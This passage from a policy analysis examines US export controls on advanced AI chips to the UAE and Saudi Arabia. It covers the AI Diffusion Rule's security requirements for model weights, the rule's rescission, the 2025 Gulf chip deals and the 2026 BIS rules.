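BIS set the national ceilings to keep clusters about 12 months, or one generation, behind the size it expected the most advanced models to need. This linked chip access to frontier capability more directly than any publicly known term of the Microsoft–G42 agreement did. But the ceilings still limited hardware, and a dangerous model can run on a smaller cluster.

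### Which attackers the security requirements would stop

Both kinds of validated end user had to meet the same core security requirements. The table shows whom each one would mainly hinder.

| Requirement | What the company had to do | Whom it would hinder |
|---|---|---|
| Physical security | Have no windows in server areas, and either constant guard patrols or an alarm system with a 15-minute response; detect and defeat tampering | Any intruder |
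| General cybersecurity | Meet a demanding US government standard for cloud services, with an accredited outside assessor confirming it every year | Any hacker |
| Storage of weights | Keep controlled weights on dedicated devices and limit how fast data can leave them | Any thief, including an employee |
| Insider threats | Run a programme to detect and manage disloyal or compromised staff | Any insider |
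| Background checks | Bar people on US sanctions lists and former employees of D:5 governments, armed forces and spy agencies | Mostly people linked to D:5 countries |
| Ownership and business ties | Rule out control or influence from D:5 countries; disclose their investments and joint ventures | Mostly China |
| Equipment | End reliance on advanced chips and networking equipment from D:5 companies | Mostly China |
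| Shipping and disposal | Track chips in transit, report losses within 30 days, and dispose of old chips verifiably | Anyone diverting chips |
| Reporting | Count chips twice a year, keep records for five years and admit BIS auditors | Anyone diverting chips, and it can expose other breaches |

The requirements for storing weights are the most relevant to frontier AI risk. The rule relied on the fact that stealing a large model over a network takes time. For every interface that gave access to the weights, the operator had to work out the data rate needed for legitimate work and cap the flow at that rate. If somebody could extract the weights within six months at the capped rate, the operator could allow access only through a narrow, closely reviewed interface. Copying out a terabyte in six months requires only about 63 kilobytes a second, so an ordinary office connection would have triggered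 the stricter requirement.

The background checks were weaker against thieves without a link to a D:5 country. The company needed a plan to vet everyone with access, but the rule's specific exclusions covered only sanctioned people and those with certain past employers. As with Microsoft's 2024 licence, a bribed technician could pass those checks, and only the insider-threat programme might catch him.

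BIS also required procedures "to address and prevent seizure of chips", though the host state could override them by force. National status gave the US some further leverage because it depended on an arrangement between the US and the host government. BIS could revoke the status if either government ended that arrangement or if a company broke the rules, and it could refuse future licences. But if the host state had already seized the chips, losing access to future shipments would punish it only slowly.

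BIS set one security standard for every controlled model, rather than requiring stronger weight security for more capable models. A model just over the threshold would have had the same protection as one trained with a hundred times more computation.

### What a UAE data centre would have had to do

If G42 had wanted to fill a large data centre in Abu Dhabi with chips under the rule, it would have applied to BIS for national status as their owner. Any separate operator would have needed its own status. G42 would have had to list its current and likely customers and explain how it could prove the chips had not left the country. BIS suggested measuring how long a signal takes to travel between the data centre and secure servers nearby, since chips moved far away would respond more slowly.

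G42 would also have had to show that it no longer depended on Chinese advanced chips or networking equipment, which goes beyond the reported ban on Huawei. The company, its parents and its subsidiaries would have had to follow US restrictions on investing in China, as if they were American. These restrictions might not have covered Lunate, the Abu Dhabi firm that took over G42's China fund, if Lunate was neither a parent nor a subsidiary of G42 and only shared an overseer with it. BIS also barred applicants with ties to bodies that it classes as military or military-intelligence end users, a condition that G42 could have struggled to meet because its chairman is the UAE's national security adviser.

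Once approved, G42 could have run AI models for customers in Abu Dhabi. It would have needed BIS's permission to train a model above the 10^26 threshold there, whether for itself or for OpenAI, but it could have fine-tuned one using up to a quarter of the original training computation. It could have held such a model's weights only in a building owned or operated by a company from the United States or one of the 18 partners. For example, G42 might have owned a building that held OpenAI's weights if Microsoft operated it.

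The rule would also have made G42 responsible for ensuring that nobody used the chips for censorship, unlawful surveillance, abusive collection of genetic data or other repression. This restriction was broader than the surveillance ban reported in the Microsoft–G42 agreement, and BIS could have enforced it by revoking G42's status. But like that ban, it would have been hard to enforce against the Emirati state, and it did not cover requests for help with a pathogen.

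### Objections and replies

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that industry, partners and allies protested about the rule's impact. Allies might have been offended because the rule's list of partners included only ten of the European Union's 27 members. Poland, a NATO ally, and Israel got the same default allowance as the UAE. American cloud companies would have had to plan their construction abroad around percentages that Washington set.

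BIS had answered some of this in the rule. It argued that a worldwide requirement was needed because Chinese companies bought chips wherever controls were absent, and that some risk of theft existed even with an approved user in an allied country. It pointed to the exceptions for small orders and approved companies, and to the freedom to use American models over a network. BIS wrote that the controls would leave "the vast majority of AI technology" alone. It also gave companies until May to prepare and to submit comments.

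These replies justify some worldwide control better than they justify ranking countries. If weights can be stolen in an allied country, a data centre's security matters more than the country it is in, and the operator of a Polish data centre with excellent security can fairly complain about its lower allowance. But BIS could have met this objection by dropping the tiers and ceilings, while still requiring anyone storing powerful weights abroad to keep them on dedicated devices and let an outside assessor check.

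### How the rule ended

The Trump administration's Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the whole rule and would later publish a formal notice and a replacement, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, as the law firm Akin reported in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

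BIS said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies with regulation and undermined US diplomatic relations, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). In these objections, BIS did not dispute that a terrorist could misuse stolen weights, or explain why weights abroad no longer needed a published security standard.

At the same time, BIS issued three guidance documents, on chips for training AI models, on preventing diversion, and on China's own advanced chips. Kharon, which sells compliance services, interpreted them as focusing more narrowly on China's access. The Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations for the next 18 months, but BIS declined to enforce it, and Morrison Foerster noted that this left companies unsure which parts were still valid.

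BIS rescinded the rule in November 2026, in the same document that restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. In its summary of *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS gave no new reason, saying only that it was formalising the May 2025 decision and that the rule had never been enforced. BIS still warned that advanced AI could help to develop weapons of mass destruction and carry out cyberattacks, but it now used this as a reason to deny computing power to companies from D:5 countries.

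The repeal took effect on 19 November. It removed several licence exceptions, as well as category 4E091 and its licence requirement for model weights. BIS said it also undid the rule's "other regulatory changes", which appears to cover universal and national status and their security requirements. Morrison Foerster identified two surviving provisions, neither of which protects model weights: an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of US controls over foreign-made chips.

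## What did the 2025 UAE and Saudi deals require?

Under the 2025 deals, the UAE promised to prevent diversion, to bring its security regulations closer to those of the United States, and to fund data centres in the United States as large as those in the UAE. Humain, the Saudi state-backed AI company, promised not to buy Huawei equipment. The governments have not published the full agreements, and the security wording in their main announcements does not refer to model weights, misuse, safety testing or dangerous capabilities. The Commerce Department attached security conditions to the chip exports it approved in November 2025 but did not disclose them.

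### The UAE framework and the Abu Dhabi campus

President Trump toured the Gulf in mid-May 2025, just after his administration said it would scrap the AI Diffusion Rule. In Abu Dhabi on 15 May, the US and the UAE announced a framework called the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The Commerce Department said in its *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* that the framework aimed to deepen cooperation on critical technologies and protect them through "a set of joint commitments". The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in its *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) that the new data centres would meet "robust US security standards", but did not name the standards.

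In 2024 only Microsoft and G42 had given assurances, but in 2025 the Emirati state also made promises. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the UAE would bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and adopt "strong protections" against the diversion of US technology. It would also invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

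Aligning regulations could mean that the UAE makes it a crime to re-export an American chip without US permission, so that Emirati police could act where US agents have no powers. It could also mean screening foreign investors in data centres. The White House named only the protections against diversion. The effect of any new law would depend on whether the Emirati state was willing to enforce it against G42.

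The investment pledge has little to do with security. It adds computing power in the United States without removing any from the UAE, so a model in Abu Dhabi would be just as easy to steal or misuse.

The partnership centres on a 10-square-mile data-centre campus that G42 is building in Abu Dhabi. Its planned capacity is 5 gigawatts, with 1 gigawatt in the first phase. The first 500 megawatts are due to come online in 2026, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. The campus is the largest of its kind outside the United States, according to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE, close enough for cloud companies to serve them quickly.

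### The reported half a million chips a year

*UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, noted that neither the White House nor the Commerce Department mentioned giving the UAE more advanced chips when they announced the deal. The well-known figure of 500,000 chips a year comes from unnamed people who described a draft.

Two sources told Reuters that the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year from 2025 until at least 2027, and possibly until 2030, according to Malay Mail (2025). G42 would get 20 percent, or 100,000 a year. The rest would go to American companies building data centres in the country, such as Microsoft and Oracle. The sources warned that the terms could still change, and one said that opposition inside the US government had grown over the previous day.

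The people who spoke to Bloomberg gave the same numbers and estimated that G42 could buy the computing power of 1 million to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips over the life of the deal, about four times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed it (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips*, 2025). The comparison appears to be with the rule's ceiling for national status, because the ordinary allowance for the whole country was much smaller. To reach that ceiling, G42 would have had to meet the rule's published security requirements, including those for storing model weights.

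The draft set the number of chips before the safeguards were agreed. One of Reuters' sources said a working group that had not yet been formed would settle the security requirements and the definition of an advanced chip. The people who spoke to Hawkins and colleagues did not know what national security conditions US officials would apply. It was also unclear whether the administration would bar data centres in the UAE from training Chinese AI models, as the Microsoft–G42 agreement reportedly had.

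The Commerce Department partly answered that question two days later, when it announced that the two governments would strengthen "Know-Your-Customer protocols" to control access to the campus's computing power. It did not say who would carry out the checks or which customers would fail them.

### American operators between customers and chips

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that American companies would operate the data centres in the UAE and offer "American-managed cloud services throughout the region". The Commerce Department added that the campus's computing power was for US hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, and "approved cloud service providers". It did not say who would approve them. In the same release, it described the campus as "operated in partnership with several US companies", which leaves G42 a larger role than Lutnick's words suggest.

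If an Emirati bank wants to use an OpenAI model in a data centre that Microsoft runs, it opens an account with Microsoft, which checks its identity and holds it to Microsoft's terms of use. The bank sends questions over a network to the model on Microsoft's machines and receives only the answers, so it never handles the chips or the model's weights. If someone at the bank asks for help with malware, Microsoft can close the account.

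This arrangement does more to address frontier AI risk than anything else the two governments announced in May 2025, even though Lutnick presented it mainly as good business. A thief of any nationality has to get past the American company's security to reach the model weights. The company's usage rules apply to approved Emirati customers as well as a Chinese customer hiding its identity. Because the company has staff and assets in the United States, US prosecutors and regulators can reach it much more easily than they can reach G42.

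But the protection depends on the company's own rules, which it can relax without asking either government unless a licence prevents this. The rules also work best when customers use a finished model. A customer who rents thousands of chips to train its own model is much harder to supervise, because the cloud company may not see what the software does. An American operator will also control a dangerous model no better in Abu Dhabi than it would in Texas.

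If the reported split is accurate, a fifth of the chips would go to G42, with no guarantee that an American company would manage users' access to them. G42 is also constructing the buildings. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to the research organisation RAND, asked how much control the United States would have over equipment "sitting thousands of miles away in the desert", according to Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025).

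### Humain and Saudi Arabia

The Saudi deals began as company announcements. When Trump visited Riyadh in May 2025, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025) promoted the kingdom's promise to invest $600 billion in the United States. The newly launched Humain announced most of the AI purchases. Nvidia said it would ship 18,000 advanced chips for a 500-megawatt Humain data centre, Axios reported. AMD announced a $10 billion partnership with Humain, and Qualcomm signed a memorandum of understanding with it. Amazon and Humain planned to spend more than $5 billion on an "AI zone", whose services would include AI agents for the Saudi government. It was unclear whether there would be any limits on who could use the chips or what they could do with them.

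In October, Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said he was confident of US approval because his company had given American officials detailed guarantees, including that it would not buy equipment from Huawei, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025). "In our case, I will never do that," he said in the interview, which The Japan Times (2025) also carried.

Amin's promise was a limited concession, because a company that wanted American chips already had a strong reason to avoid Huawei's. In May, the Commerce Department had announced that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "anywhere in the world violates U.S. export controls", as Fortune (2025) reported. The promise goes further by covering all Huawei equipment, including the networking gear that carries data between chips. But it applies only to Humain among Saudi companies, and it does not prevent a Chinese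 customer from renting Humain's chips.

When Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington in November, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025) announced an AI memorandum of understanding that would give Saudi Arabia American systems "while protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence". This presumably meant Chinese influence, since Saudi Arabia is itself foreign. On 19 November the two countries announced that their foreign ministers had signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Saudi Arabia, US Sign Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership*). It is unclear whether the partnership and the memorandum are the same document.

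In their *Joint Statement* (2025), the ministers said the partnership covered the supply of advanced semiconductors, AI infrastructure and applications, training for Saudis, and investment. Saudi Arabia would use its land and energy to build clusters for "local, regional, and global demand". Its published security terms amount to a few words, and the ministers set no rule about customers or operators, even though global demand includes Chinese demand.

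Humain used the visit to announce much larger projects. Fortune (2025) reported in November that Humain's plans included a project with Nvidia and Amazon to put 150,000 Nvidia chips in Riyadh data centres, and the 500-megawatt data centre for xAI. Al Majalla's *The full list of Saudi–US deals clinched in Washington* also includes a 2-gigawatt supercluster with the start-up Luma AI, and a data-centre project with AMD and Cisco that would start at 100 megawatts and might grow to 1 gigawatt.

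If Amazon and xAI run their own sites, they will control customers' access to the chips, much as Microsoft does in Abu Dhabi. But that control would come from commercial contracts. In their November announcements, the two governments did not require American companies to operate Saudi data centres, so Humain could run other sites itself unless its licences forbid it.

### The wording of the announcements

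The security and safety language that the governments used in six announcements is short enough to list.

| Announcement | Security or safety wording | Danger it most clearly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department on the UAE campus, May 2025 | "safeguarding advanced AI technologies"; "stringent measures to prevent diversion and ensure controlled access to technology"; "Know-Your-Customer protocols"; "strong security guarantees to prevent diversion" | Diversion, including by remote access |
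| UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs on the framework, May 2025 | "ensure the protection of such technologies"; "robust US security standards"; "responsibly deploy AI infrastructure" | Unclear, though security standards could hinder any thief |
| White House on the UAE deals, May 2025 | "align their national security regulations"; "strong protections to prevent the diversion of U.S.-origin technology"; "ensuring U.S. security interests" | Diversion |
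| White House on the Saudi deals, November 2025 | "protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence" | Probably diversion to China |
| US–Saudi *Joint Statement*, November 2025 | "economic security partnership"; "deepen shared security commitments" | None in particular |
| Commerce Department on the chip approvals, November 2025 | "rigorous security and reporting requirements"; "monitor compliance on an ongoing basis" | Unknown |

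None of these phrases refers to model weights, misuse, safety testing or dangerous capabilities. Officials did not raise those subjects elsewhere in the two Commerce Department releases, the two White House fact sheets or the US–Saudi statement either. "Responsibly deploy" comes closest to safety language, but it is vague and describes the building of infrastructure.

In a September 2024 statement, archived by the American Presidency Project, the US and UAE said they wanted AI standards that would "safeguard human rights and fundamental freedoms". The absence of that wording in 2025 suggests that American officials no longer saw the behaviour of AI systems as a subject for these talks. It did not remove a working safeguard, because the wording was not binding.

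The UAE made broader claims. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025), its ambassador in Washington wrote that approved Emirati organisations would follow "extensive physical and cybersecurity protocols" under the Regulated Technology Environment, G42's compliance framework. He promised regular audits, third-party validation and oversight by both governments. He also said that American companies' involvement would protect the technology from "diversion or unauthorized access", which covers more than diversion to China.

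Two months later, his *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on America's AI Action Plan* (2025) mentioned a "Gold Standard" for securing "AI models, chips, data and access". Securing a model could well mean protecting its weights. If the Regulated Technology Environment works as he described, it would address theft by anyone and include outside checks that the Microsoft–G42 agreement apparently lacked. But an ambassador has good reason to praise his country's safeguards, and Al Otaiba did not publish the protocols or name the auditors.

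### Six months from announcement to approval

The May announcements did not authorise any shipments. That same week BIS issued guidance that effectively required the Commerce Department's approval for any deal, a department official told Axios. In August Humain still lacked US approval for its 18,000 Nvidia chips. According to the trade publication Capacity, it had local permission to buy them, and Amin described the US approvals as "formalities" that the company would begin "very, very soon".

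The Commerce Department did not approve exports to G42 and Humain until 19 November. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* gave the amount as "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)". Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, confirmed that this limit applied to each company, though the statement could be read as giving a total for both.

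These quantities were modest compared with the plans. G42 received about a third of one year's allocation under the draft. Humain's approval would cover less than a quarter of the 150,000 chips it had just announced with Nvidia and Amazon, although Amazon could apply for its own licences.

Officials did not explain the delay. Middle East AI News' *US–Saudi Strategic AI Partnership signed* noted that final policy on the Gulf had taken longer than many expected, and that the White House wanted investment in return for easier exports. Al Otaiba credited "sustained engagement between both governments" in his *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025). The two sides may have spent the time negotiating over security, money or both. Microsoft had received approval for its own GB300 chips in the UAE in September, two months before G42, which is consistent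 with Washington trusting an American operator more than an Emirati one.

The Commerce Department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It said BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" and would monitor compliance. The present tense may mean that BIS was explaining finished conditions to the companies, or that it was still working out the details after announcing the approvals.

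Outsiders cannot tell which dangers the conditions cover, because "reporting requirements" could refer to several kinds of report. Companies might have to report the serial number and location of every chip, which would help BIS detect transshipment; every attempt to copy a model's weights, which would help it detect theft; or the results of safety tests, which would give it information about the models themselves. Al Otaiba's account of the Regulated Technology Environment makes it plausible that G42's conditions include protection against theft, but the department has not confirmed that its licences require the framework. Humain's guarantees are even harder to assess, because Amin named only the Huawei pledge.

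The table compares what the two countries and their companies are publicly known to have accepted.

| Condition | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Government's security promise | Align regulations with US rules and prevent diversion | Protect US technology from "foreign influence" |
| Operators | American companies to run the campus, with a reported fifth of the chips for G42 | No requirement in the November announcements |
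| Customers | Identity checks, with details unpublished | No requirement in the November announcements |
| Huawei | G42 agreed in 2024 to remove its equipment | Humain promised not to buy its equipment |
| Investment in the United States | Data centres to match those in the UAE, within a $1.4 trillion pledge | Almost $1 trillion, across all industries |
| Chips approved in November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents for G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents for Humain |
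| Conditions on those chips | Security and reporting requirements, undisclosed | Security and reporting requirements, undisclosed |

The UAE accepted more conditions than Saudi Arabia, at least in public, and got more in return. The first batch of advanced chips had arrived by May 2026, according to the UAE Embassy. The National (2026) reported that in July BIS gave the Emirati government and approved companies licence-free access to further chips, a step BIS called "consistent with" the May 2025 framework.

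### The argument in Washington

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, objected before Trump reached Abu Dhabi. He called for "scrutiny and verifiable guardrails", Hawkins and colleagues reported. On the day of the announcement, his committee introduced a bill that would make the Commerce Department require location checks for advanced chips.

Five Democratic senators and two Democratic members of the House followed on 16 May with a complaint that Trump had offered the chips "without credible security assurances to prevent U.S. adversaries from accessing those chips" (Warner, Coons and colleagues, 2025, *Warner, Coons, Shaheen, Reed, Kelly, Himes, Krishnamoorthi on Trump's Middle East AI*). They pointed to G42's history with China and feared that the United States could come to depend on the Middle East for AI as it depends on Taiwan for advanced semiconductors.

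Three days later, eight senators, including Elizabeth Warren and the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, wrote to Lutnick and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. Their letter (Senate Democrats, 2025) came closer to addressing frontier AI risk. They warned that AI infrastructure was important for developing systems "that can be used to create bioweapons", carry out cyberattacks and "supercharge mass surveillance". They wanted guardrails to protect human rights and to prevent the technology from being passed to Russia and China, but did not ask for security for model weights or tests of dangerous models. They also alleged that Trump was benefiting personally, because Saudi and Emirati funds had bought his family's cryptocurrencies.

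In July, Warren and a Republican senator, Mike Rounds, accepted that the Diffusion Rule had been too complicated, but asked for a replacement that would keep most AI infrastructure in the United States and put "strong, robust security requirements on overseas facilities", according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Senators Warren and Rounds Call on Secretary Lutnick and Secretary Rubio* (2025). Such requirements could protect model weights from any thief, as those in the old rule would have.

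The administration's reply was mostly about diversion. The Hill's *Trump walks 'geopolitical tightrope' in AI race* reported that Lutnick cited the UAE agreement's "strong security guarantees". David Sacks, the White House AI adviser who had helped negotiate with the UAE, acknowledged that a Chinese back door was a concern "we have to take seriously". He said the deals contained "extensive security requirements", according to Fox Business' *Trump's AI czar says it's 'very important' to partner with Middle East*, but he did not list them. In July he said he knew that the Gulf partners would "honour our security agreement", The National (2025) reported.

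Sacks also thought people exaggerated the danger of smuggling. He told an audience in Riyadh that it was "not a risk with a friend like Saudi Arabia at all", according to WBOW. In June he argued that AI chips sit in server racks that are eight feet tall and weigh two tons, so they "don't walk out doors", as Alper reported in *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled* (2025). This is a fair point about a large data centre that inspectors can visit, but a source had told Reuters in February that organised smugglers were moving AI chips to China from countries including the UAE. A Chinese company could also rent the chips over a network, or a spy could copy a model's weights, without moving any hardware.

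Sacks's main argument was about competition. He wrote that China of course wished it had made the deals itself, according to The Hill. In March 2026 he called the decision to sell chips to the UAE a turning point in making American technology a dominant standard (Combs 2026, *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'*). Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, argued in a 2026 memo, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, that codifying the security standards would encourage emerging markets to choose American technology over Chinese.

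Warner and colleagues rejected the premise that China would supply the Gulf if the United States did not, arguing that China made fewer chips in total than the deals offered. The figures available in 2025 support them. Just Security's estimate of China's 2024 output of Huawei's main AI chip was less than half the number of chips the UAE alone hoped to import each year. If China could not have supplied the Gulf, the United States could have asked for more in return for its chips, including published rules on securing model weights.

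## What do the US rules of 2026 require?

Since July 2026, the Emirati government, G42, Core42 and eight American companies have been able to receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence. Saudi Arabia received no exemption, so exporters still need a licence to send advanced chips there. A second rule, in force since November 2026, requires a licence when a data centre anywhere outside the United States gives companies based in Macau, China and other D:5 countries more than a modest amount of computing power. Neither BIS rule requires anyone to protect model weights or test a model for dangerous abilities.

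### Why BIS upgraded the UAE

The July rule removed the UAE from Country Group D:4 and from D:3, which covers chemical and biological weapons concerns. It put the country in A:5, alongside NATO members and other close partners. Reuters' *US makes it easier to export certain military items* noted that the UAE is the only country in A:5 outside the multilateral export control regimes, in which supplier countries agree on common controls. BIS issued the rule as final, without inviting public comment.

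BIS's reasons in the Federal Register mainly concern defence and money. The United States had named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, and BIS praised its "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. BIS also called the UAE the largest US trading partner in the Middle East and valued its investments in the United States at more than $1 trillion. Another reason, directly relevant to diversion, was that the UAE has its own system for controlling sensitive exports and cooperates with BIS against illicit buyers. None of BIS's reasons concerned the security of AI models.

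The UAE seems to have gained access to the chips because it supported the US war in Iran. *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times, said that Emirati forces had carried out dozens of air strikes on Iran and intercepted hundreds of missiles. Emirati officials then lobbied the White House directly, citing India, whose trade benefits had improved after it became a Major Defense Partner in 2016. An American official said that fighting alongside the United States had shown the UAE to be a reliable ally. Its part in the war is decent evidence that the Emirati state will not help Iran, but much weaker evidence that the operators of a data centre in Abu Dhabi would spot a Chinese tenant behind a front company, and no evidence that they could keep out a hacker.

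Critics suspected that a business deal with the Trump family was another motive. Four days before President Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoon and others had agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company the family started. Democrats called this a major conflict of interest, but the White House denied there was one.

### Who no longer needs a licence

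BIS's licence requirement for advanced chips does not normally apply to countries in A:5, so moving the UAE there would have ended the requirement for the whole country. BIS kept it by naming the UAE in the rule. Exporters still need a licence unless the final recipient and "all end users" are approved entities, which fall into three groups.

| Approved entity | Advanced chips without a licence | Military and other sensitive goods under a standing exception | Expiry |
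|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027, unless BIS acts |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |

The first group excludes state-owned corporations and the contractors and grantees of government agencies. A ministry can therefore receive chips freely, but a company it hires to run its data centre would need its own approval. The standing exception for sensitive goods, Strategic Trade Authorization, lets the American companies import equipment such as thermal cameras to guard their data centres.

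It isn't clear how the words "all end users" apply to cloud computing, and BIS did not settle the point in July. An Emirati bank that rents time on G42's chips uses them in the everyday sense. But BIS had long advised that a company renting out computing capacity was not exporting anything to its customer, as WilmerHale noted. If the bank does not count as an end user, G42 can rent its licence-free chips to any customer that other rules don't exclude.

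### How other companies can win approval

A company that wants to join the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. BIS then has five days to notify the applicant. Applications are judged case by case on US national security and foreign policy interests, including the company's ability to comply with the rules and its record of doing so.

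This gives officials wide discretion. They could refuse a company that stores model weights carelessly, but BIS published no weight-security standard that applicants must meet. Under the Diffusion Rule, G42 would have needed an outside assessor to confirm its cybersecurity every year. Thirty days is also a short time to examine a large data centre's defences. The defence secretary is not among the officials the commerce secretary must consult, even though some Pentagon officials earlier had doubts about G42.

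### What approved entities must do

The July rule does not require encrypting or isolating model weights, vetting staff, testing models or reporting dangerous capabilities. Approved entities must still follow BIS's older controls on use, including weapons-related ones, and they need a licence to pass chips on to an unapproved company in the UAE. BIS relaxed one restriction, on goods for missiles and drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres, because it applies to countries in D:4.

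BIS estimated that the wider set of exceptions would spare exporters about 50 licence applications a year. That saves little paperwork, but each application gave BIS a chance to attach conditions, as the Commerce Department did for G42's chips in November 2025. BIS did not write equivalent conditions into the exemption.

The US and the UAE have also linked chip access to security outside the rule. After a meeting on 26 March 2026, the State Department promised the UAE continued access to American AI chips "with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). It also acknowledged progress on G42's compliance framework, the Regulated Technology Environment. Nobody has published the standard G42 would have to meet, or said whether it would lose the exemption if it failed.

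Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, said the company would not relax its controls and would keep implementing the framework it had designed with advice from Microsoft and the US government, according to The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026). He described physical protection against diversion and "logical security" governing access to the systems. Logical security could also hinder a thief with no link to China. Al Kaissi was describing his own company's plans, and BIS could not punish Core42 under the July rule for changing them. But Core42 has a strong reason to keep its word until April 2027, when it needs BIS's goodwill.

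### The "US company" clause

BIS approved G42 and Core42 for only 270 days. It wrote in the rule's preamble that if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they will have to apply through the advisory-opinion process to stay approved. But under the regulation itself, even if they have become U.S. companies, their approval expires automatically on that date unless BIS issues a further notice.

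BIS did not define a US company. Export-control experts told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such language and did not know whether to take it seriously. G42 might only have to incorporate in a US state, or it might have to sell a majority stake. It could also place its most sensitive operations under a separate board with US control. BIS called the eight exempt American companies "U.S.-headquartered", which is a different test, since a company can incorporate in Delaware and keep its headquarters in Abu Dhabi.

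G42 appears to be considering becoming mostly US-owned. People familiar with the discussions told the Wall Street Journal that Emirati officials had indicated in the months before the rule that the company planned to do so. In September, Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026). Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous and said there had been no final decision. G42 declined to discuss the talks.

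Washington's purpose is also uncertain. EnterpriseAM suggested that officials might want a checkpoint in case technology leaks to China, leverage in wider economic talks, or an American stake in a valuable company. A checkpoint would make sense for security, but one would then expect BIS to say what G42 must show to pass it.

American ownership would give US courts and regulators more authority over G42. US investigators with a warrant can demand data that American companies hold abroad, which could help them trace a customer who used a model to plan an attack. The same power would damage G42's business of selling "sovereign AI", computing that customers' governments can keep under their own laws. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that it would "fatally compromise the core pitch".

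A change of owner would not by itself make model weights harder to copy, and the buildings would still be in the UAE. Letting the approval expire would also be a slow remedy for a breach, because the July rule does not require G42 to return or switch off chips it already has.

### The November rule on renting computing power

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its second rule on 15 November 2026. The rule took effect on 19 November, with comments open until 19 January 2027. Unusually, the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale took this as a sign that the government was split over whether to act at all. "Super intelligence" is BIS's new term for artificial intelligence, adopted under an executive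 order, so the rule covers the same kind of chips as earlier rules.

The rule is an end-use control, meaning that the licence requirement depends on what an item will be used for, not where it goes. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips with "knowledge" that they are bound for a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Under US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that this is the case.

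Suppose a server maker wants to supply Nvidia chips to a G42 data centre. It first has to get information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls them directly or indirectly. If G42 refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes the supplier knows of the prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. If G42 discloses that a Singapore company with a Chinese parent will rent computing power above the limit, the supplier needs a licence. BIS decides such applications case by case.

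The duty continues after delivery. If the Singapore company started below the limit and later rented more, G42 would need a licence even though the chips had not moved, because BIS treats the change of use as a transfer. The supplier must warn G42 of this when it sells the chips. Holland & Knight explained that BIS also counts indirect service, such as renting chips to a non-Chinese company that trains models for a Chinese one. Data centres that already provided covered companies with this much computing power must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue.

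BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", which rank products, videos and other content for users. A data centre can use any number of chips to choose videos for a Chinese social-media company if the exporter reports the arrangement and the system does not generate new content.

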